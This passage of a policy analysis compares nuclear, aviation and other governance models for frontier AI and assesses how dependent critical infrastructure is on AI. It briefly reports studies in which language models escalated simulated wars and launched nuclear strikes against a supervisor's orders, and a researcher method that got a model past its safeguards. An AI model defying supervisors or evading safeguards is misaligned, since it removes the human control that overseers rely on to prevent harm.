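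Help with safety is easier to give but hard to limit to states that accept the bargain. Ding, whose work Hatz also reviews, studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with Russia and China. He found that rivals could share simple measures fairly easily, while complex ones required close technical work and trust because each side risked exposing its own secrets. Similarly, any state can use a published method for testing AI models, but engineers helping a foreign laboratory secure its systems would have to see those systems first.

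None of these matches what Article IV offered in 1968. A package of chips, early access and security warnings might still be enough for many countries, provided the main suppliers jointly backed it.

### From an inspector's finding to a penalty

Benefits give a country a reason to join, and fear of a penalty helps keep it compliant afterwards. The nuclear system imposes penalties slowly. Inspectors report to the IAEA's director general, who reports to a board of 35 governments. If a majority of the board finds a state in non-compliance, the Statute requires the board to inform the UN Security Council. The Council can order sanctions or even force with nine votes out of fifteen, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the order. Those five are also the countries that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons.

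The UN Security Council acted fast in 1991 because a coalition had just defeated Iraq in war. It required the destruction of Iraq's secret nuclear programme as a condition of the ceasefire, and inspectors dismantled what the bombing had missed. The United States invaded in 2003 even though inspectors had found no sign that the programme had restarted.

The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in April 1993, within a year of the first suspicious measurements. China was unwilling to support sanctions, and the Council only asked North Korea to cooperate. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium program in exchange for fuel oil and a US promise of two reactors. When that deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after the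 test. It has tightened them since, but North Korea has kept its weapons.

*Iran.* Exiles revealed Iran's hidden plants in 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board reported the country to the UN Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited its programme and the Council lifted the sanctions. The deal included a "snapback" process, which the Arms Control Association describes as one "that cannot be blocked". If any participant complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them off, so a veto would bring them back. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then exceeded its limits. Britain, France and Germany used the snapback in September 2025.

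It worked as law, but much less well in practice. Iran said it would suspend its cooperation with the IAEA (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). A year later, the UN committee meant to oversee the sanctions was reportedly paralysed (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*).

The board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, and Israel began bombing its nuclear sites the next day (Reuters, *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Inspectors have had no access to the key sites since then (Gauquelin and Zappei, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). On 9 September 2026, more than a year after the bombing began, the board referred Iran to the Council again, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. China and Russia voted against (Washington Examiner, *IAEA reports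 Iran nuclear program to UN Security Council*), and either can veto any further action by the Council. In November, Iran's Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that chooses the supreme leader, called on the authorities to consider leaving the NPT, according to Xinhua. A lawmaker said on 23 November that parliament had registered bills to leave the treaty, according to the Russian magazine Profil.

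In 2023, Afina and Lewis called the IAEA's safeguards extraordinarily successful. They credited the agency with helping to reverse the behaviour of every violator it had caught except North Korea, "including thus far in Iran". The claim about Iran no longer holds. Comparing the two countries also reflects badly on the treaty, because two nuclear-armed states bombed Iran, which had stayed in the treaty and had no bomb, while nobody has attacked North Korea, which left and built one.

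An AI agreement that used the same route would do worse because the process is too slow for AI and subject to a veto. The September 2026 referral concerned the uranium traces of 2019 and 2020, about six years earlier. The IAEA board holds about five regular meetings a year, and a developer could start and finish a 29-day training run between two of them. The two countries most able to break a limit on frontier models are both permanent members of the Council, so either could veto action against itself.

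The United States and China would have to rely on the threat to resume building to hold each other to an agreement, as the US-Soviet missile treaties did. The snapback is worth borrowing for other countries. Chip suppliers could agree in advance to stop shipments to a country when inspectors report a serious breach, and to restart them only if the suppliers vote to do so. No supplier could then veto the cut-off to protect an ally, though it could still break the agreement and ship the chips. Chips already delivered would also keep working, so the cut-off would punish a country for a finished training run without undoing the run.

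### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

Even so, nuclear weapons have spread slowly. In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the thought of 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There were four when he spoke, and there are nine now. North Korea is the only member to have developed a bomb since the treaty took effect in 1970, and it announced its withdrawal before testing one. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

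Sceptics reply that countries joined because they had already decided against the bomb, usually because of their alliances. There is good evidence for this. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 while its government was pursuing a weapon, and dropped the project after Washington threatened to withdraw its support. Taiwan was also a member, and American pressure finally ended its programme in 1988. The United States could threaten both because they relied on it for protection.

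But alliances do not explain every case. Neutral Sweden gave up a serious weapons project in the 1960s. Argentina and Brazil wound theirs down around 1990 without an American guarantee, as civilian governments replaced military ones, and joined the treaty only later. South Africa dismantled its bombs before it joined. These cases also count against the treaty as a cause, because each state made its decision before joining. The treaty let neighbours check that the state was keeping to its decision, which probably made the decision last longer than a change of government alone would have.

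The treaty seems to have had a modest effect by itself and considerably more where a powerful state was willing to press an ally to comply. It had the least effect on countries that feared attack and had no protector, such as Pakistan. The United States could make a similar offer in AI, promising allies its best models and help against AI-run cyberattacks if they build no frontier systems of their own. But an ally could rely on American nuclear protection without ever using a nuclear weapon itself, whereas it would want to use AI throughout its economy and would have to trust a foreign supplier not to cut it off.

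### Treaties bind states, and companies build the models

Every violator in that history was a government that ran its own programme. Companies in a few countries now build the frontier models, and a treaty binds them only through national law.

International rules can reach private companies through their governments, so private ownership alone is not the difficulty. IAEA inspectors have worked for decades in company-owned power stations because the host state has accepted inspections and requires the owner to comply. After Khan's network came to light, a 2004 Security Council resolution also required every country to make it a crime to help private groups get nuclear weapons. An AI agreement could similarly require each government to license its frontier developers.

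Perry World House thinks private involvement could make agreements on military AI less certain and shorter-lived, but could also help negotiators. Companies publish some of their standards and testing methods, which negotiators can refer to more easily than those of a classified programme.

A government that wants to act can move far faster against a company than the Security Council can against a state. In June 2026, for example, Washington froze Anthropic's models overnight. The freeze also showed how crude this power is without rules written beforehand. According to Dodge and Hochberg, the Commerce Department's letter left it unclear whether the restrictions applied to the models, their use or both.

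Responsibility is harder to assign for AI models than it was for reactors. An American company can train a model in a Malaysian data centre, with staff in London, and sell access to it in Brazil. A treaty would have to say which government is responsible for that training run, most obviously the company's home country or the country where the chips are. Publication is an even harder problem, because Article I of the NPT is based on governments deciding whether to transfer weapons. A company can post a model's weights online before its government has made any such decision, and only a law already in force could stop it.

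## Models other than the nuclear one

Governments control most dangerous technologies without anything like the NPT. Aircraft, medicines and pathogens all have their own rules, and critics of the nuclear comparison usually want AI to follow one of these examples. How well each set of rules would work for AI depends on the danger, which can range from a criminal who has copied the weights of a capable model and runs it on rented chips to a government racing to train a system far stronger than anyone else's.

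### Aviation standards

ICAO, the UN's civil aviation organisation, has 193 member states. It tries to make flying safe everywhere and does not restrict who can have aircraft. ICAO maintains more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, on matters from pilots' licences to airport lighting, and typically takes about two years to produce a new one. A council of 36 states adopts each standard by a two-thirds vote. The standard takes effect at least three months later unless a majority of all member states disapprove, according to Dempsey (2015). A country that does not follow a standard can tell the council how its own rules differ.

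ICAO also audits its member governments, but not airlines. Its auditors work through a standard list of questions about a country's aviation law, inspectors, licensing and accident investigations, and mark each answer satisfactory or not. The country's score is the share of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. The average for audits between 2022 and 2024 was 68.67%, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. Countries scored only 56% on investigating accidents and 57% on fixing safety problems they already knew about.

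The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) relies on governments to enforce its safety standards because it cannot ground an airline itself. If its auditors find that a government is letting an operator fly below the minimum standards, at immediate risk to international aviation, they declare a "significant safety concern" and send the technical details to every member. Other governments then decide whether to admit that country's aircraft. They don't need a Security Council vote, because each government controls its own airspace. After ICAO raised such a concern about Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted the concern in 2017.

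Horowitz and Kahn prefer this kind of model. In AI Frontiers, they argue that governance should suit a technology that is already widely available, and that existing bodies cover almost every field where people might use AI, from consumer products to bank loans and weapons testing. They also say that upgrading those bodies would be quicker than creating new ones, and that common standards would help countries trust one another's AI. Their other examples include the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. But the FDA can keep a drug off the market, and ICAO has no such power over aircraft, so an "FDA for AI" would be much stricter than an "ICAO for AI".

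The main reply to Horowitz and Kahn is that standards suit known failures. Aviation became safe largely because investigators could study each crash and regulators could change the rules before many more aircraft had the same fault. That approach works for AI systems that give bad medical advice or approve the wrong loans, but it works badly for a failure that nobody has seen and that might be too large to learn from. Two years is also a long time to write a rule, since AI companies may release several generations of models before it is finished.

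Standards would do even less about a race. An airline wants to meet international rules because it has little use for an aircraft that cannot land abroad. A government racing for a military advantage has no such reason to comply, and the treaty that created ICAO does not cover military aircraft. Standards could make criminal misuse harder by requiring developers to guard their weights and test models before publishing them, but criminals will not follow the standards once they have a model.

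### Making society harder to attack

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, assume that capable models will spread. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that nonproliferation is brittle because governments have to watch more developers as training gets cheaper, and one leak or uncooperative country can undo the effort. They also argue that restricting AI to a few licensed companies would concentrate power in those companies. If everyone then relied on the same few models, a flaw in one of them would affect many users at once.

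One alternative to the nuclear model is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks and recover from them. This approach would put most defences against misuse outside the AI model. A model asked to write a polite email about an unpaid invoice cannot verify that the invoice is real, but an email filter can detect that the same sender has written to 10,000 strangers, and a bank can delay a payment to a new account. These defences work whether or not the criminal uses AI, and whichever model they use.

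Resilience is therefore the best of the alternatives for dealing with a copied model, but it depends on whether defenders can keep up. A software company can send out a fix within days, but developing, making and distributing a vaccine against a new pathogen takes far longer. Defenders also have to protect everything of value, because a criminal needs to find only one weakness. For some biological attacks, it may be much easier to prevent access to the model than to withstand its misuse.

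The objection about concentrated power is strongest against rules that keep newcomers out but let the leaders continue. It is weaker against a limit on training that also applies to the leaders, since that gives no company the exclusive right to build something stronger. But whoever enforced the limit would gain considerable power over the industry.

Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is less useful against a state racing to develop advanced AI. They expect AI to change society over decades, because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly, and they doubt that one developer could suddenly gain overwhelming power. They also exclude military AI from their analysis. If they are right about the pace, the race is less dangerous than many people fear. But if change comes faster than they expect, defences such as better email filters and faster vaccine development will not do much to restrain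 the state that wins.

### A lead as time to prepare

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former member of OpenAI's board, also rejects nonproliferation as the main answer to misuse. She wants governments to prepare defences during the "adaptation buffer", her term for the delay between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability.

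Suppose, for illustration, that the first developer spends $100 million training a model with a dangerous skill, and the cost of matching it falls by a factor of three each year. A group with $1 million could train its own after a little over four years, so the buffer would last at most that long. If the cost fell sixfold each year, the buffer would last at most about two and a half years. If another company published an equally capable model after nine months, the buffer would end then, and theft could end it immediately.

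Anthropic used this kind of buffer when it gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview. How much the extra time helps depends on how defenders use it. Governments could identify which defences would take longest to build and start on those when a capability first appears, or earlier if testers can predict it.

Toner's idea also answers Horowitz and Kahn's question about what governments should do with the time they gain from export controls. They should use it to prepare defences. Even leaky chip controls can still be useful if they delay a capability's spread until most defences are ready. But the buffer is the time a capability takes to spread from the leader to everyone else, so it helps little when the leader is the danger.

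### Banning particular military uses

Governments can also leave AI development alone and prohibit certain uses in war. They did this with blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely, and armies gave up little by agreeing. The ban is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties under which countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention.

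An expert group met formally for 30 days over three years to discuss what rules might contain, and adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair said the agreed elements cover human judgement and control, testing and risk reduction throughout a weapon's life, and responsibility for its use. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced major last-minute changes. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and wanted each state to decide how it keeps human control.

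The July draft had already lost some of its strictest parts. It would have prohibited using weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. But it did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, and it no longer restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for both the ban and the restriction. It pointed out that a civilian bus may carry soldiers for an hour and then return to ordinary use before the weapon strikes.

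On 21 November 2026, the treaty's members agreed in Geneva to start developing rules on killer robots, with two years to do so, but left open whether the result would be legally binding. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador said, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The treaty works by consensus, so a single country can block any text.

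Even a strong ban would be hard to verify, because two drones can look identical while only one has software that lets it choose its own targets. The ban would not bind criminals, but smaller military stocks of such weapons would reduce the risk, also raised by the ICRC, that criminals buy or steal them. A state could comply fully with the ban while racing to train a stronger model. The ban might limit how that state could use the model in war, if the state still complied after winning the race.

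### Whether AI researchers should lead arms control

Progress on arms control for military AI depends on technical work that few diplomats can do. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that AI researchers should therefore take a leading role. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory.

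One comparison is between AI and the missiles covered by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement shows whether a military AI model will behave dangerously. Researchers can examine parts of a model's internal workings, but experts do not yet agree on what would count as proof.

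Some of the evidence for concern comes from simulations. Rivera and colleagues had five language models play national leaders in imagined conflicts. All of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or even nuclear options. Xu and colleagues later tested 12 models and found that they could launch simulated nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning did not solve the problem. The models in both studies are now old, and role-play differs from real war. But the results support the narrower claim that two governments relying on AI for military decisions could not yet assure each other about how their systems would act.

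Fujimoto and Benz want researchers to define which capabilities an agreement should prohibit and to build tools that check for them. They also suggest monitoring compute only in military AI projects, where they suspect it tracks danger more closely than in AI generally. This would spare civilian companies from monitoring, but the suspicion is untested. The proposal also faces the difficulty Daley described, that one data centre can serve both customers and armed forces. A government could also train a model as a civilian project and hand it to the army later.

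They acknowledge Coe and Vaynman's point about exposed secrets, and the objection that arms control may upset a balance of power that was preventing war. They also accept that it may be too early for formal limits, and that governments could begin by being more open about their military research.

There is a strong case for involving AI researchers but a weaker one for having them lead. In Geneva, experts had already agreed on a description of the weapons, but the talks stalled because powerful governments did not want binding rules. A better test would not have changed that by itself. Researchers probably have more influence over decisions their employers make, such as whether to release a model that could help someone build a weapon.

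A project for this kind of early restraint began in April 2026, when more than 100 people from AI companies, governments and research institutes met at Asilomar in California. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes the aim as agreeing on limits before militaries adopt a technology and it becomes hard to restrict. The organisers later published seven principles, including meaningful human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Several leading AI companies support the process, and a second conference is due in April 2027. The principles are not binding, but a company can apply them to its next release without waiting for a treaty.

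### State disclosure and audit laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that apply directly to large AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks and protects its model weights. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who warn of serious dangers.

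New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and, from 2028, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which no state had required before.

These laws mainly target companies that know about a danger and don't disclose it. Under SB 53, the developer writes its own framework, and the state can fine it for breaking its commitments but cannot require it to commit to more. An independent auditor makes it harder for a developer to depart from its published plan. The fines are small, however. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered. The leading developers will probably worry more about lawsuits and bad publicity.

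A security framework may prevent a criminal from stealing a model's weights, and promptly reporting a theft may warn others, but neither recovers the weights. State laws also do not apply to a foreign government's training project. They could still make a treaty easier to verify, because auditors who examine AI companies every year would gain much of the experience that international inspectors need.

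### Combining the models

Because each of these models leaves gaps, some researchers would combine parts of several. Hatz describes proposals that take functions from the IAEA, ICAO, the IPCC and CERN, and a prediction that AI will be governed by many overlapping institutions with no central agency. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) concludes that AI governance cannot simply copy an existing body, though it credits aviation and shipping with combining standards, accident investigation and audits in one system.

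The most systematic version comes from Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. They propose four institutions:

- A commission like the IPCC would establish what scientists know about AI's benefits and risks.
- A governance organisation would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance, borrowing from ICAO, the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering.
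- A public-private partnership would give poorer countries access to advanced AI, much as Gavi helps them obtain vaccines.
- A research project like CERN would give safety researchers computing power and access to leading models.

They also judge which functions would make AI development safer and which would reduce the dangers of rivalry between states:

| Function | Safer development and use | Less danger from rivalry |
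|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Maybe | No |
| Agreement on benefits and risks | Yes | No |
| Joint development of frontier AI | Maybe | Maybe |
| Wider access to AI | Maybe | Maybe |
| Safety standards | Yes | No |
| Help in applying standards | Yes | No |
| Monitoring compliance | Maybe | Yes |
| Control of inputs such as chips | Maybe | Yes |

Only monitoring and control of inputs get a clear "yes" for rivalry, and these functions most resemble nuclear safeguards and export controls. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring between major rivals to be very difficult, though they think an agreement might manage competition on a smaller scale. A hybrid therefore still has the nuclear model's problems when a state is racing, but it lets countries begin with research and standards while they work on the harder parts.

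Combining functions can also create conflicts. A partnership that spreads powerful AI may give members the dangerous capabilities that another body is trying to contain. The IAEA has faced a similar conflict since 1957, but reactor fuel is easier to track than the use of a general-purpose model.

Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) would add penalties to the aviation model. An international organisation would certify countries whose regulation of civilian AI met minimum standards. Certified countries could ban imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified ones and refuse to sell them specialised chips. Certification might require them to write both restrictions into their own law. An audit would then have commercial consequences, much as ICAO's finding did for Thailand.

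This would put real pressure on a country that imports its chips and sells its products abroad, and could persuade it to police the data centres that criminals rent. The United States and China would feel less pressure, because few countries could afford to stop trading with either. A military project would also fall outside the scheme. Trager and colleagues focus on civilian AI partly because it seems more advanced than military AI and easier to regulate, but a government that lost access to civilian models could respond by building its own.

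## Dependence on AI in critical infrastructure

Trager and colleagues propose that certified countries refuse to supply chips to uncertified ones, and a regulator might order a company to switch off a dangerous model. How much harm either measure causes depends on who uses the AI and for what. If critical infrastructure (systems whose failure would quickly endanger life, security or the economy) uses the AI, withdrawing it could do some of the damage the measure was meant to prevent.

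### Remove the AI and ask what fails

The test of how much a service needs its AI is what would fail if the AI were removed, how soon, and what would replace it. A service that merely *uses* AI would carry on much as before. One that *relies* on AI would become slower, worse or more expensive, but a substitute would keep it going. One that *depends* on AI would fail or badly degrade, because no substitute is ready.

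Whether a substitute counts as ready is a matter of timing. Let H be how long the service can manage without the AI before serious harm begins, and S how long the operator needs to get a substitute working. The service depends on its AI if S is longer than H. Three invented cases show the difference:

| AI system | What replaces it | H | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts replies to a water company's customers | Staff write the replies | Weeks | Hours | Use |
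| Forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand | An older statistical method, with more power stations on standby | A day | An hour | Reliance |
| Screens payments at a bank that has dismissed its fraud reviewers | New reviewers, whom the bank has to hire and train | Hours | Months | Dependence |

General surveys of AI adoption record whether an organisation uses AI, so all three would count as users. They measure how widespread use is but provide almost no information about dependence.

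S can also grow without anyone noticing, because people lose skills they don't practise. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may explain the drop, but if the AI caused it, then the substitute for the AI, doctors working without it, got worse while the AI was working well.

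### What official bodies have measured

Financial regulators have come closest to measuring dependence. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75% of the firms they surveyed used AI. The firms rated 16% of their AI uses as highly important to the business. A third of uses came from outside suppliers, and only 2% involved decisions made without human involvement. In April 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that trouble at a few AI suppliers could threaten the whole financial system if firms could not switch quickly to others. This is the same as the dependence test, but the committee did not estimate how long switching would take. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, reported that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring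 AI and lacked common definitions and data.

The US government's health IT office found that 71% of American hospitals had predictive AI built into their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Such software may, for example, estimate which patients are likely to get worse. A nurse can still check the patient, so this looks like use or reliance rather than dependence, but the survey did not cover how a ward would cope without the software.

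Official evidence on the power sector is mostly advice. In December 2025 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Australia and several other countries published principles for using AI with the computers that control physical equipment. They advised operators not to let language models make safety decisions in these systems and to make sure people could take over. Nobody has published figures on how many utilities follow the advice. Utilities also expect to need AI for defence. Coe, who works on resilience at the American Public Power Association, told S&P Global in July 2026 that utilities would have to produce fixes as fast as attackers with frontier models find flaws. This is only a plan, but it suggests that utilities may come to depend on AI because attackers have it. Human analysts may be an adequate substitute for defensive AI when the attackers are human hackers, but a poor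 one when the attacks come from a model.

Evidence on dependence on AI is thinnest for communications. European telecoms regulators listed the main uses of AI in 2023, including traffic management, network planning and fraud detection. There seems to be no official estimate of how a network would perform if its operator had to turn these systems off.

In December 2024, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the agencies' first assessments of AI risk across American infrastructure. None of the assessments measured both how likely a harm was and how severe it would be.

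Much of the AI in these sectors also has little to do with frontier models. Software that forecasts electricity demand or flags suspicious card payments is often small and specialised, and a limit on the largest training runs would not affect it. So even a good measure of dependence on AI in general would overstate how much frontier controls could harm infrastructure.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

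On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Three days later the US Commerce Department put both under export controls.

The US government's order barred only foreign nationals from using the models, whether inside or outside the United States, and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic cut off all users, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

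| Date | Who had access |
|---|---|
| 9 June | The public to Fable 5, selected partners to Mythos 5 |
| 12 June, evening | Nobody outside the company |
| 26 June | A set of US organisations to Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls |
| 1 July | Users worldwide to Fable 5. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 |

The public lost access to Fable 5 for 18 to 19 days. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 had waited two weeks. According to Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, there were more than 100 of these organisations, and Anthropic described them as operating and defending critical infrastructure.

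The episode was an easy test of dependence. Customers had had Fable 5 for three days, too little time to build much around it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, which Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* names. For most users, S was close to zero. The same order would have done much more damage two years after release if hospitals and banks had built services on the model and Anthropic had retired its older ones.

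The withdrawal also shows that such an order can block legitimate uses along with harmful ones. Officials acted after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic tested the method and reported that several weaker models, one of them Chinese, could find the same flaws. If so, the order took a tool from people defending networks while denying attackers very little. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company promised, to get the controls lifted, to search for security problems itself, tell the government about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models. It also trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99% of the time but interrupts more harmless programming work.

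### The Pentagon's dispute with its supplier

By June the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that one part of the government considered the company too dangerous for its own use, while another considered Anthropic's models too dangerous for foreigners.

The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

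The six-month grace period is among the few official hints of how much a military needs a particular AI supplier. It suggests officials thought replacing Claude would take more than a few weeks. It does not prove dependence, because a political deadline may be longer or shorter than the work requires, and nobody has published an account of what would have failed without the grace period.

In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case,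 and as of mid-November the September ruling stood.

This dispute exposes a weakness in selling access to a model rather than releasing its weights. The developer can refuse dangerous customers, which helps nonproliferation, but the same power worries customers that depend on the model. If the US military does not trust an American company with the power to cut off its access, Brazil's power grid operator has even more reason to want its own copy, or a freely available model that nobody can withdraw. If developers use access as leverage too often, they could speed up the spread of weights.

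### Chinese models in American companies

Open-weight models create the opposite problem, because once a company has downloaded one, neither the developer nor a government can easily withdraw it. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees warned that American companies were coming to depend on Chinese open-weight models.

In a report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), committee chairs wrote that replacing Chinese open-weight AI models "can take months of work". They consider the models harder to trace than equipment, because companies adapt and rename them and build them into other products. The report gives figures of several years and billions of dollars for removing earlier foreign technology, chiefly telephone-network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it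 because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) applies those figures to the AI models, which makes the chairs' warning more alarming than it was in the report.

The delivery company DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. It had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and said it could switch away from most of them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.

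Airbnb and DoorDash are not critical infrastructure, and a late food delivery does little harm, so a six-month S does not make the country dependent. The concern would be greater for a utility with a similarly embedded model, but Beijing could not cause a blackout by cutting off a model that already runs on American servers. Airbnb and DoorDash have no commercial agreement with the Chinese developers and pay them nothing. China could withhold future versions, and the committees say it has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The more immediate risks are hidden flaws in the models and the harm to the United States if it banned them.

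The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. This would be useful regardless of one's view of China, because spending figures miss free models and an operator cannot estimate S for a model it does not know it has.

### Does dependence make control more urgent?

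Some argue that dependence on AI makes control more urgent because it raises the harm from failure or misuse. Dependence does raise the harm from failure. If a hospital cannot work without a model, a fault in the model becomes a medical emergency, and if a thousand hospitals share the model, they all have the emergency at once.

Backups, staged updates and safety regulation help protect against a faulty update to an existing model, but a limit on training runs does not. The limit would help with a different danger, that a much more capable model might act against the people operating it. Dependence would make such a model harder to switch off, which is a good reason to set limits on development before infrastructure relies on models that capable.

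Misuse of AI can cause harm with less dependence on AI than the argument assumes. In late September and early October 2026, a hacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The banks were vulnerable because they depend on computers, and they would have been just as vulnerable if they had used no AI.

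The outages of November 2026 do not directly support the argument either. Within a week, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. There was no evidence that AI caused them. Officials and the companies also said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages, according to the Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). AI may have contributed indirectly, because organisations are hurrying to fix software flaws that it has found, and hurried fixes can break things. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such work. The grounding of flights does illustrate a very short H, since airlines could not wait even a day for the network.

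### Does dependence make control impractical?

A second argument is that dependence makes AI harder to restrict, so governments must act early or lose the chance. This is half of the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what harm it does.

Some invented numbers show how the two arguments interact. Suppose a government suspects that a widely used model is dangerous. If it leaves the model running, there is a probability *p* of a disaster that costs X and also forces everyone to stop using the model. Losing the model costs *c* a day until substitutes are ready, which takes S days. Switching the model off now costs *c*S for certain and avoids an expected loss of *p*(X + *c*S). The net benefit of switching it off is therefore

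*p*X − (1 − *p*)*c*S

Dependence appears on both sides of the comparison, as the two arguments say, but it does not cancel out. The precaution brings about for certain an outage that would otherwise have happened only with probability *p*. As S grows, the case for switching off gets weaker. If *p* is 10%, X is 5,000 and *c* is 10:

| Days until substitutes are ready (S) | Net benefit of switching off |
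|---|---|
| 0 | 500 |
| 30 | 230 |
| 56 | About 0 |
| 180 | −1,120 |

On these numbers, a government that would switch off a model with a ready substitute should leave the same model running if replacing it would take six months. If X is catastrophic, at 50,000, switching off is worthwhile for any replacement time S up to about 550 days. Officials who are unsure about X would still feel the certain loss from switching off much more than the uncertain harm from leaving the model running. A company that wanted to escape regulation would also have an incentive to make itself hard to replace.

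Dependence does make sudden restriction more disruptive, but it does not follow that restriction must come early or never. Governments have restricted things that people already depended on. In the 1980s, refrigerators, air conditioners and asthma inhalers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries first froze their consumption of CFCs and then cut it in steps, ending most of it by 1996. Inhalers were exempt for years afterwards. Industry used the time to develop substitutes.

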